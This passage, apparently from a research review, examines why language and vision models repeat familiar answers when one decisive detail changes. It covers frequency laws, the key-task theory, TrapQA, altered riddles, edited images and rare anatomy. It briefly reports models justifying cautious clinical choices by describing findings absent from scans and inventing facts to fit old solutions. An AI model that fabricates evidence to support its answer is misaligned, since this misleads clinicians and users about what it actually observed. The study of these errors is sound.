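R = α log(P ÷ P_c)

Here α and P_c are constants. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as many errors as going from 10:1 to 50:1. Errors also rose with the logarithm of model size and with the logarithm of the statement's length relative to its distinguishing part. These curves predicted error rates for models fine-tuned on invented facts written in ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8%.

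When this happens, the model answers as if the distinguishing part were missing from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which answered 0% when asked how likely it is that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box will be alive when the box is opened. When the prompt described the box at greater length but still said that the cat was dead, GPT-4o answered 50%, the answer to the famous thought experiment.

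This is good evidence that frequency can cause the error, because the researchers controlled the frequencies. It is harder to say how large the effect is in ordinary use. The statements in the main experiment consisted of randomly chosen tokens, so a model could not use knowledge about the world to recognise that the distinguishing part mattered. For a question about a dead cat, a model can draw on plenty of other text about death. The finding that larger models do worse may also depend on this artificial setting. The logarithmic rule must also fail at some point, since an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

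*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes another controlled experiment, in which the training text mixed correct answers with answers that followed a consistent but false set of rules. When 60% of the answers followed the false rules, the model preferred such answers in 72% of test pairs. At 80%, it preferred them in 90%.

### The latent key-task model

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn the frequency account into a probability model. In this account, a language model identifies a key in the prompt, retrieves a task that goes with it, and generates an answer. A key is a salient feature of the prompt, such as "50 metres" or "car wash". A task is the kind of problem that the key calls up, such as choosing transport by distance or checking that an errand is feasible. Keys and tasks are "latent" variables,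 meaning that they are part of the theory but are not observed directly.

Training text supplies a prior probability for each pair of key and task:

π(k) = occurrences of key k ÷ occurrences of all keys

π(t | k) = occurrences of k with task t ÷ occurrences of k with any task

π(k, t) = π(k) × π(t | k)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that short distances make up 10% of all keys and that 80% of them are paired with choosing transport by distance, which gives that pair a prior of 0.08. If car washes make up 0.5% of keys and 80% of them are paired with bringing the car, that pair has a prior of 0.004. The prior odds are then 20 to 1 in favour of choosing transport by distance.

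Given a prompt z, the language model does not commit itself to one pair. It weighs the pairs by their posterior probability and mixes the answers that they lead to:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

The sum runs over every pair of key and task, and the last term is the probability of answer y if that pair is the right reading of the prompt.

Hu and colleagues then narrow the problem to two competing pairs, one leading to the shortcut answer y_s and one to the correct answer y\*. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

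- Only the two pairs matter, and all others have negligible probability.
- The prompt does not change the relative odds of the two keys, or of the two tasks once the key is fixed.
- Each pair almost never produces the other's answer, and the shortcut pair is at least as confident in its answer as the correct pair is in its own.

It follows that

P(y_s | z) ÷ P(y\* | z) ≳ [π(k_s, t_s) ÷ π(k\*, t\*)] × [P(y_s | z; k_s, t_s) ÷ P(y\* | z; k\*, t\*)] ≳ 1

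The sign ≳ means "at least about". The first bracket is the ratio of the priors, which is 20 in the example. The second compares how strongly each pair predicts its answer, and is at least 1 by assumption. The shortcut answer is therefore at least about 20 times as probable as the correct one, which gives it a probability of about 95% or more.

If evidence from the prompt favours the correct pair by 8 to 1 and the two pairs have equal confidence, the odds for the shortcut fall from 20 to 1 to 2.5 to 1 (20 ÷ 8). The probability of the correct answer rises from 5% to 29%, but the shortcut remains more likely, at 71%. The evidence would have to favour the correct pair by more than 20 to 1 to make the correct answer the more likely one.

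A second theorem gives a lower bound on the resulting error, measured as the distance between the model's probabilities and those of an ideal predictor. The bound is half the sum of the model's margin for the wrong answer and the ideal predictor's margin for the right one. In the example, these margins are 0.43 and 1, so the error is at least 0.71. The theorem gives a minimum error when the model follows the shortcut, but does not help explain why the model follows it.

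Hu and colleagues distinguish two ways the shortcut can lead a model to the wrong answer. In "key-selection bias", the model relies on the wrong feature of the prompt, such as the distance in the car-wash question. In "task-retrieval bias", the model picks up the right feature but retrieves the wrong relation. Hu and colleagues illustrate the second bias with a prompt that describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers. Training text links special relativity to Einstein so strongly that a model may choose him despite the "not".

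### Does the prompt shift the odds?

The assumption that the prompt leaves the relative odds unchanged comes close to assuming the conclusion. Hu and colleagues define the shortcut as the pair that is more frequent in training, so if nothing in the prompt can change its advantage, the model must favour it. Taken literally, the assumption also implies that a model gives the same answer whether or not the decisive detail applies, as long as the prompt presents the same two keys. The distance experiments by Li and colleagues contradict the assumption, because the errand lowered the odds of walking even where walking remained the preferred answer.

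Hu and colleagues restrict the assumption to keys that rarely occurred together in training. They argue that a model that has often seen both keys in one context can learn which of them matters there and avoid the error. This is plausible, but the restriction makes the theory hard to test without access to the training text.

They also give a version of the argument in which the prompt counts as evidence. The prompt may multiply the weight of any pair by a factor between 1/B and B, where B is at least 1. In the worst case for the shortcut, the prompt divides the shortcut's weight by B and multiplies the correct pair's weight by B, which shifts the odds by a factor of B². The shortcut still dominates if its prior advantage is greater than B². In the example, evidence of 8 to 1 corresponds to a B² of 8, so the shortcut dominates with its prior advantage of 20.

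This reply avoids the circularity, but it depends entirely on B, which nobody has measured. When a detail logically settles the question, its weight should have no upper limit, so a low B is the failure that needs explaining. Frequency explains why the shortcut is strong, but not why a conclusive detail has only limited weight against it.

The proof also has a smaller gap. It drops a factor that compares the share of each key's uses that comes from the two tasks, on the grounds that this factor is bounded. But if the two tasks account for all uses of the shortcut key and only a tenth of the uses of the correct key, the factor is 0.1, which is enough to cancel a tenfold advantage in the priors.

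Experiments on other tasks show that the effect of added information on models' answers varies widely. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) describes logic puzzles with several valid solutions. On one set of puzzles, the solutions that models gave least often made up as little as 4% to 10% of their answers when any valid solution was allowed. When the researchers added facts that ruled out every other solution, the models found these solutions 95% to 100% of the time. The added facts also made the puzzles easier, and a solution that a model seldom gives is not necessarily rare in its training text. Even so, the models followed decisive information despite a strong default.

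van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found both outcomes for a single piece of information in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave models openings such as "In 2027 there" and checked whether the next word was in the past tense or in the present or future. In the OLMo 2 models, whose training text is public, the choice of tense closely followed counts of years and verbs in that text. The researchers then used a system prompt to tell models that the current year was a different one. When asked for the year, the models gave the new one 94.6% of the time. The point at which they switched tense matched the new year only 1.7% of the time. One statement in the prompt can thus fully change an explicit answer while it barely touches a learned association.

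### Scientist QA

Hu and colleagues tested their theory with TrapQA, a benchmark in two parts. The larger part, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. The researchers collected 9,090 profiles from Wikipedia, removed the names and used text similarity to find the closest pairs. Google's Gemini then wrote a description that fitted both scientists, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The choices are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, and the last fact rules out Einstein.

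Each model answered once with only the two names as options and once with both scientists' profiles in the prompt. It also answered two separate yes-or-no questions, in this example whether Einstein had won the prize and whether Witten had, to test whether it could give the relevant facts in isolation. No model had access to web search.

| Model and thinking setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Both facts known | Errors when both facts known | Share of all errors with both facts known |
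|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 0% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 0% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 0% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 0% | 87.0% | 6.2% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 0% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
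| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% |

DeepSeek without reasoning had the highest error rate, at 37.2%. The rest of the description fits both scientists, so a model that ignored the decisive last fact and guessed would be wrong about half the time. The fact therefore helped DeepSeek only a little.

Errors almost disappeared when the profiles were in the prompt, even though the decisive fact was worded the same way. GPT-5.2 went from more than 300 errors to none. The models could therefore understand and apply the fact, but without the profiles they often failed to recall the matching information about two people and compare it.

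In six of the eight settings, more than half of the errors came from cases where the model had answered both yes-or-no questions correctly. Hu and colleagues conclude that ignorance alone cannot explain the errors. This is convincing for DeepSeek without reasoning, whose error rate was 34.5% when it knew both facts and only slightly higher, 41.3%, when it didn't. For GPT-5.2 at high effort, the rates were 6.2% and 37.2%, so ignorance mattered much more. Lucky guesses also inflate the number of known facts, because a model that knows one fact and guesses the other will get both right half the time.

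More thinking usually reduced errors. Claude's fell by about three quarters and DeepSeek's by slightly less. Among questions with both facts known, Claude's error rate fell from 19.0% to 2.6%. This is consistent with the written steps bringing the facts into the text before the model answers. However, GPT-5.2 improved only slightly, and Gemini made 92 errors with more thinking and 73 with less. Gemini's low error rates may partly reflect its role in writing the questions.

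Models also made more errors when they lacked the fact that rules out the wrong scientist than when they lacked the fact about the right one. This held in all eight settings, and Hu and colleagues see it as support for their theory, because a model can still take a shortcut that it cannot rule out. The difference ranges from 2 to 32 percentage points, but the largest gaps are for Gemini and are based on a few dozen questions.

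All eight settings missed the same ten questions. If the errors were independent, all eight would almost never miss even one question in common. Hu and colleagues attribute the shared misses to common shortcuts, mostly about education and awards. But mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, so these questions need a separate check.

The errors also occur with subjects other than scientists. In an extension with 1,500 questions, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 92.8% of questions about athletes, 90.4% about musicians and 82.6% about buildings.

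### Fame does not produce the shortcut

If frequency drives the errors, models should tend to choose the more famous scientist, whose name appears more often in training text. Hu and colleagues scored fame by the length of a scientist's Wikipedia page, its views and its external links. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of questions. Errors were less common in those questions, in every setting:

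| Model and thinking setting | Errors when the wrong candidate is more famous | Errors when the wrong candidate is not more famous |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% |

When a model got exactly one of the two facts right, it chose the more famous candidate in only 45% to 50% of cases. Questions that included someone from the most famous 1% were easier in all eight settings.

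Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a specific association, such as one between a person and an award, rather than a general preference for famous names. Their theory allows for this because its prior concerns pairs of keys and tasks. But they did not count those pairs in any training text, so the frequencies that would confirm the theory remain unknown. They acknowledge this and call their evidence behavioural.

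Frequency may also help a model reject the common answer. Training data contains more text about a famous scientist, so the model is more likely to have learned the fact that rules that person out. This interpretation fits the finding about the excluding fact. If it is right, more text about someone strengthens both the shortcut and the knowledge needed to reject it, and name counts alone cannot predict which effect will be larger.

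### Everyday choices

The second part of TrapQA, Real-Life Constrained QA, has 500 questions, each with two possible actions. Hu and colleagues took the strongest associations from a database of word associations and used them as tempting cues. GPT turned them into short scenarios, and Claude checked the results. In one scenario, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. In another, the user has a message for a projection operator who is busy running live captions, and should send it by chat instead of walking up to talk.

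Gemini 3.1 Pro made 18 errors (3.6%), GPT-5.2 made 44 (8.8%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 81 (16.2%) and DeepSeek's non-reasoning model made 182 (36.4%). On 211 questions, at least one of the four models was wrong. The models had the most trouble with questions where an item had to be present for a test. On 59% of those, at least one model was wrong, compared with 12% of questions about a label attached to a container. The groups of questions differ in size, and Hu and colleagues do not claim that any group is inherently harder.

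These scenarios state the constraint or make it easy to infer, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain most errors. But the test is unpaired, like BrainBench, so a model that habitually chose to bring the object along would score well. The questions also do not vary how common an association is, so the errors show that tempting cues can override the constraint, but not that training frequency is the reason.

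### Detecting the errors

Hu and colleagues also tested automatic detectors of wrong answers on Scientist QA, using answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| What the detector uses | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, both facts known |
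|---|---|---|
| The model's internal activity (three methods) | 0.57 to 0.66 | 0.57 to 0.73 |
| Uncertainty or disagreement among answers (three methods) | 0.53 to 0.58 | 0.52 to 0.59 |
| One-sided check against the profiles | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Check that compares both profiles | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Detectors based on uncertainty did little better than chance because the wrong answers were often confident. Asking a model how sure it is has the same weakness. DeepSeek without reasoning reported an average confidence of about 85 out of 100 for both right and wrong answers, though Gemini at low effort reported 97 for right answers and 76 for wrong ones. The check against both profiles worked very well, but it needs information that nearly eliminated the larger models' errors when included in the prompt.

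### Typical events and possible events

A related test compares the probabilities that models give to sentences, without asking a question. In their Sherlock Holmes study, Michaelov and colleagues compared events that are unlikely but possible with events that are impossible. For example, a guest could conceivably discover the cure for a disease, but a medication could not, even though "medication" fits the topic better than "guest". This fit is a surface cue, and the decisive detail is that the discoverer has to be alive.

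They tested 35 models that had been through pretraining only, on 154 sets of English sentences and a smaller number in Mandarin. A model was right if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. The results for Pythia 12B, a model that the team studied throughout its training, are typical of the pattern:

| Possible ending to "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ..." | Impossible ending | Pairs of this kind that Pythia 12B got right |
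|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% |
| doctor | medication | 92% |
| guest | stamp | 74% |
| guest | medication | 29% |

Language models appear to do very well when the possible event is also the typical one. When typicality no longer helps and the topic favours the impossible word, they can do worse than chance. In English, none of the 35 models did better than chance on this comparison. Larger Pythia models did no better than smaller ones, and more training did not help. Pythia 12B scored 46% before training and 29% at the end. Models also did better when the possible word was common and worse when the impossible word was common.

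A sentence can be improbable for many reasons besides describing an impossible event, so the probability a model assigns it is an imperfect guide to what the model has learned. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead recorded a model's internal activity on matched pairs of sentences, for example one probable and one impossible, and averaged the differences. They then used this average difference to classify new sentences.

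In models with at least 2 billion parameters, predictions based on internal activity matched or beat those based on sentence probability at every distinction tested, including on pairs designed to mislead. The results for smaller models were much less clear. One test sentence describes someone about to clean a cloud, which only 5% of people judged possible. The prediction based on the internal activity of Google's Gemma-2-9B was 9%, while the one based on sentence probability was 57%. A model's internal activity can therefore indicate that an event is impossible even when the probability it gives the sentence does not.

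## Altered puzzles and unusual images

Outsiders rarely know which associations a commercial model has learned, but they can safely assume that its training text included the most famous riddles many times. Researchers can therefore take a puzzle that the model already solves, change one detail so that the well-known answer becomes wrong, and count how often the model still gives that answer. The original puzzle is the common pattern, the changed detail is the decisive detail, and the well-known answer is the shortcut answer.

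One such puzzle has three ants on the corners of a triangle. Each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edge, and the solver must find the probability that two of them collide. There are eight equally likely combinations of directions, and the ants avoid each other only if all three walk clockwise or all three walk anticlockwise. The answer is therefore 1 − 2/8, or 3/4. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) changes the puzzle so that all the ants walk clockwise, which means they never meet and the probability is 0. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

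Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made similar changes to 30 riddles. Three of them show how small the change can be:

| Familiar riddle | Familiar answer | Altered version | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people each take one of six eggs from a basket, but one egg is still in it. How? | The last person took the basket too | Five people each take an egg | There were six eggs and only five people |
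| Three girls share one umbrella and stay dry. How? | It isn't raining | The girls have three umbrellas on a rainy walk | Each has her own umbrella |
| Which room is safest: one on fire, one with an assassin, or one with a lion that hasn't eaten in three years? | The lion's, because the lion is dead | The first room is empty, and the lion hasn't eaten in three days | The empty room |

The Inverse Scaling Prize, described by McKenzie and colleagues in 2023, was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In several winning tasks, models had to follow an instruction that conflicted with memorised text. One task, Memo Trap, asked them to finish a famous saying with an unusual word, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder". Another task redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit.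 In a third, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistakes, but they tended to correct them. These results suggested that better memory for common text can make such errors more frequent, although on some prize tasks the trend reversed in still larger models.

### Phantom Recall

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles by hand, changing a number, a constraint or some other detail so that the answer changed. They tested six commercial models and five small open ones, all from 2025 or earlier. The models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. On the altered ones, the best commercial model, OpenAI's o3, solved 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 54.4%. GPT-4o solved 29.5%. The open models ranged from 22.1% for Mistral 7B to 49.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

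"Phantom recall" is the researchers' name for confidently repeating a memorised solution that no longer fits. The scores count wrong answers of every kind, so GPT-4o's 105 errors are an upper limit on how often it repeated the old answer. Some of the altered puzzles also have a new trick. In one, a man calls his dog across a river and the dog arrives with dry fur. The usual answer is that the river is frozen. The altered version takes place on a hot, rainy day, and its official answer is that the dog is bald. A model could easily miss that answer without recalling the old one.

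According to the paper's abstract, models did much worse than people, but the study includes no score for human solvers. Its "human accuracy" is the models' accuracy as marked by three human graders.

The wrong answers are sometimes more informative than the scores. One altered puzzle offers a condemned man a room "full of fireplace of raging fires", a room of trained shooters, and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three days. The official answer, which is debatable, is the first room, because the fires are in a fireplace. GPT, Gemini and Claude all chose the lions, reasoning that three days without food would leave them dead or too weak to attack. This is false, and the reasoning comes from the original riddle, in which the lions have gone much longer without food. All three models included the changed detail, "3 days", in their explanations, but made up a fact about lions that made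 the old solution fit, much as o1 had made up a forehead cuff in mARC-QA.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. The advantage was less consistent for Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 puzzles that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, but it failed on 25 that the older model solved. Each comparison involves two different models, so written reasoning is only one possible cause of the difference.

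### Riddles without a trick

Fascendini and colleagues tested a narrower kind of change. They paired each of 30 riddles with a look-alike that has the same structure and length but no trick, so a literal reading gives the answer. A model that takes the shortcut on a look-alike gives a clever answer instead of the literal one. This error resembles over-activation, because the model acts on a trick that is absent.

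Nine models answered every riddle and look-alike ten times. The researchers asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, and no model used its reasoning mode. A hundred adults each answered six items on paper, with no time limit. The last column of the table comes from a separate memory test, described below.

| Solver | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on look-alikes | Genuine riddles reproduced almost word for word |
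|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Average of the models | 84.9% | 50.7% | – |
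| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

The models scored low on look-alikes even though the scoring accepted any listed answer that made logical sense, including some that kept the old trick. One riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Sunday, and the answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the look-alike, he leaves on Monday. A model could still get credit for saying the horse was called Sunday, as long as its answer treated Monday as the day the cowboy left.

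Of the models' errors on look-alikes, 90.8% came from looking for a trick. People tended to make the opposite mistake, and 57.6% of their errors on genuine riddles came from reading the question too literally.

The human scores show that the look-alikes are easy enough to solve, but are weaker evidence that people resist a familiar answer. Fascendini and colleagues discarded responses from participants who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no memorised answer to repeat. Luchins's water jars and the chess experiments suggest that people who know a solution often apply it where it fails.

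### A test for memorised riddles

Fascendini and colleagues tested which riddles nine models had memorised by giving them the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asking them to continue it word for word. All nine completed the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth" almost exactly. Models that reproduced more riddles also tended to solve more of them (rank correlation 0.88).

When a model's continuation was one standard deviation closer to the original text, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the look-alike were 0.76 times as high. That would lower a 50% success rate on a look-alike to 43%. Recall explains this difference well, whereas a general weakness at reasoning would have lowered both scores.

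The effect is modest, though, and a model that has memorised a riddle can still solve an altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86% of the look-alikes, compared with 34.6% for Claude. The memory test does not explain this difference.

### The surgeon riddle and medical ethics

In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. If the text already identifies the surgeon as the boy's father, there is no riddle to solve.

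Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and other institutions tested models on altered versions of this riddle and on medical-ethics cases in which the usual dilemma had been resolved. A dilemma about parents who refuse treatment for their child, for example, disappears if the parents agree to it. The results were published in July 2025, and Mount Sinai's summary was that even the most advanced models made surprisingly simple mistakes. According to the passage of the paper quoted by Mind Matters (2025), the models often gave the expected answer without adapting it to the case. The researchers ran each question ten times on seven models, so the pattern does not depend on a single unlucky response.

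The ethics cases are closer to ordinary use than riddles are. A user who asks how three girls stayed dry under three umbrellas is probably testing the model, but a doctor who describes an agreement with a patient's family needs advice that accounts for the agreement.

### Could the model be correcting a mistake?

Someone who types a famous riddle with one word changed may have misremembered it. If most such users meant the original, answering the original is the best single guess and a sensible use of the evidence. One of the three models that got the ant puzzle wrong gave this reason, writing that it was interpreting "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction". That correction is defensible because the wording is odd: an ant with only one option has nothing to pick at random. The other two models made the same substitution without mentioning it, so a user who meant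 the altered version would have no easy way to spot the problem.

Fascendini and colleagues consider a related objection, that looking for a trick is rational because nearly every riddle in the training text has one. They reply that, whatever this behavior is called, the models do not check whether the content requires a trick. Their data show that this claim is too strong. Models looked for a trick in 82.7% of genuine riddles and 49.7% of look-alikes, so the changed words did influence them. People's rate fell further, from 63.3% to 11.6%, a drop of about 52 percentage points compared with 33 for the models.

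The prompt also required one definitive answer, so a model could not easily allow for a possible mistake by answering both versions.

To reduce errors, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told the five open models not to use memorised solutions or assume a standard interpretation that the text did not state. If the models had mainly been correcting supposed mistakes by the user, these instructions should have removed most of the errors. Accuracy rose by only 4.7 to 10.1 points, and the best of the five still solved only 56.4% of the altered puzzles. Small models do not always follow such instructions, so the test is suggestive at best, but attempts to correct the user seem unlikely to explain most of the remaining errors.

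### Familiar pictures with one change

The typing-error explanation is less plausible for pictures. A user who shows a model a photograph of a five-legged dog and asks how many legs it has wants the number in the picture.

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. Its vision encoder turns the image into numbers, which a language model uses to write an answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers edited images to add a leg to an animal, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a chessboard, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

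| What the models had to count or judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Legs on an animal with one extra leg | 2.1% |
| Rows or columns on a board with one added or removed | 2.3% |
| Features of an altered car or shoe logo | 6.1% |
| Stars or stripes on an altered flag | 9.3% |
| Marks in the odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.4% |
| Pieces on a chessboard with one removed or replaced | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions, half of them altered to reverse the answer | 50.9% |

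The average score across the seven tasks was 17%, and 76% of answers matched the familiar one. The score for optical illusions was higher only because half of the images were unaltered, so the familiar answer was still correct for them. Models gave the familiar answer about three quarters of the time whether or not it was correct.

All five models scored 100% on unaltered pictures. Vo and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that the models knew the subjects, but it does not show that the models counted anything. A model that recognises a puma can answer "four" without counting its legs. As with the paired tests of everyday questions, only the altered picture can distinguish counting from recall.

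Two further results suggest that the models were recalling familiar answers. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name on an altered image, such as "Adidas" on a logo with four stripes, accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points. When they removed the background, which often helps to identify the subject, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38% and the share of familiar answers fell from 76% to 35%. That share fell by about 41 points but accuracy rose by only 21, so many of the answers that stopped matching the familiar one were still wrong. Those errors are more likely to come from poor counting than from recall.

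A common pattern need not come from training. Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of marks per cell follows a regular pattern with one exception. When models miscounted the exceptional cell, 56% of their wrong answers were the number that would fit the pattern in the surrounding cells.

It hardly helped to ask the models to check their answers, to tell them to rely only on the image, or to show them correctly labelled examples, such as pumas with five legs. Some reasoning models questioned whether the examples were valid. As reasoning got longer, accuracy on the questions analysed rose to about 40%, then fell. Models may reason longest about the images they find hardest, so the decline does not prove that extra reasoning causes errors.

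People given limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, so the images are not trivial for people either. The images are also artificial, and many came from image generators, so a model could have some reason to disregard a dog's fifth leg as an editing error.

### Rare anatomy

Medical scans avoid that problem because some people really have six fingers or one fused kidney. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 100 images of rare anatomical variants with an image of typical anatomy. The set includes X-rays, ultrasound scans and photographs. Its 34 questions cover basic observations, such as how many kidneys are visible or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on.

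The ten models in the study's main comparison averaged 73% on typical anatomy and 34% on rare variants. Across all 25 models tested, the averages were 71% and 28%. Three medical students, in their third, fourth and sixth years, averaged 91.2% and 83.0% on the same images. The students had little radiology experience, so the rare images were readable without specialist training.

The table gives results for six of the models. The last column shows how much less often each model gave the familiar answer when the anatomy was rare. It is the model's accuracy on typical anatomy, where the familiar answer is correct, minus its share of familiar answers on rare anatomy. This measure corresponds to selectivity in the tests of everyday questions.

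| Solver | Correct on typical anatomy | Correct on rare anatomy | Familiar answer given on rare anatomy | Decline in familiar answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% | 30.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 40.8% | 48.2% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 31.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% | 12.1 |
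| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% | 18.9 |
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% | 79.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of the 25 models on typical anatomy but one of the weaker ones on rare anatomy. A model that ignored the image and always described textbook anatomy would score 100% on the typical images. Gemma 3 4B ranked fifth on rare anatomy and had only a small gap between its two scores, but these results are also misleading. It gave the familiar answer almost as often on rare images as on typical ones, and the gap was small because it did poorly on both.

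Depending on the model, between 41% and 95% of errors on rare anatomy matched the typical answer. Models reported two kidneys in 96% of cases where the patient had a single fused one, and five fingers in 74% of cases where there were more. Matching the typical answer is strong evidence of a preference for typical anatomy when many wrong numbers are possible. It is weaker evidence when a question has only two answers, such as which side the heart is on, because any wrong answer is then the typical one. The students made far fewer errors, but 69% of those errors also matched typical anatomy.

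Larger models did barely better on the rare images. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, accuracy on typical anatomy rose from 71.0% to 78.0% between the smallest model and one with more than a hundred times as many parameters, while accuracy on rare anatomy rose only from 25.0% to 25.9%. Increasing the reasoning effort of three frontier models changed their accuracy on rare anatomy by 4 points or less. A prompt warning that the image might show a rare case raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for seven of eight models and lowered it by 6 points for the eighth. When the models were allowed to answer "Unsure", they did so on only 2.5% of the rare images.

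### When caution replaces the familiar answer

Mayer and colleagues also wrote questions about clinical decisions for 70 of the images. One shows an early pregnancy scan and asks whether to recommend a routine follow-up or genetic counselling. The correct choice depends on whether the fetus has a visible nasal bone. Now the models did much better on rare anatomy than on typical anatomy:

| Model | Correct on rare anatomy | Correct on typical anatomy | Average of the two |
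|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 22.9% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 42.9% | 61.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.1% | 20.0% | 48.6% |

Each question had two options, so a model that ignored the image would score 50% on average. The written reasoning suggests that the models preferred the more cautious option, which was correct for rare anatomy and wrong for typical anatomy. In several cases, they justified that choice by describing findings that were not in the image. A test with only the rare images would have hidden this over-activation.

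These questions are few and sensitive to wording, and Mayer and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. Still, the results show that the same model can favour the typical answer when describing a scan and the exceptional one when recommending what to do.

### Failing to see and failing to report

A model that reports two kidneys may have detected the fused kidney in the image but answered according to the usual anatomy. Or it may never have extracted the kidney's shape from the image, leaving it little besides the usual anatomy to base its answer on.

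Vo and colleagues looked for the missing information inside vision encoders. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the number of legs from an encoder's output, and it was right 95% of the time. The encoder had therefore captured the extra leg, which suggests that the information is lost later. But outsiders cannot examine the encoders of the five commercial models in the main test, so the result may not apply to them. A probe trained only to count legs may also pick up a signal that the language model has not learned to use.

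Models trained specifically to count scored 36% on the altered pictures, about twice the average of the five leading models, and gave the familiar answer less than half as often, so better counting reduces the error. Small details were also harder. Accuracy was 0.4% on car logos and 17.6% on shoe logos, perhaps because the logo takes up less of the picture on a car. Weak perception, unlike recall alone, predicts a difference of this kind.

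Mayer and colleagues changed what the models expected by telling them that each image probably showed a particular unusual feature, and that they should answer otherwise only if they had direct visual evidence. On images of rare anatomy, the suggestion was correct and GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95%, but it could have achieved this by copying the suggestion. The results on typical images are more informative because the suggestion was wrong there. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80% to 42% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 43%, although the images were the same as before.

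The models' correct answers about typical anatomy therefore depended heavily on their expecting typical anatomy. The image still had some effect, since GPT-5 rejected the suggested answer far more often when that answer was wrong. The experiment does not show whether the models extracted too little from the image or gave too much weight to the text, because either would make them follow the suggestion.

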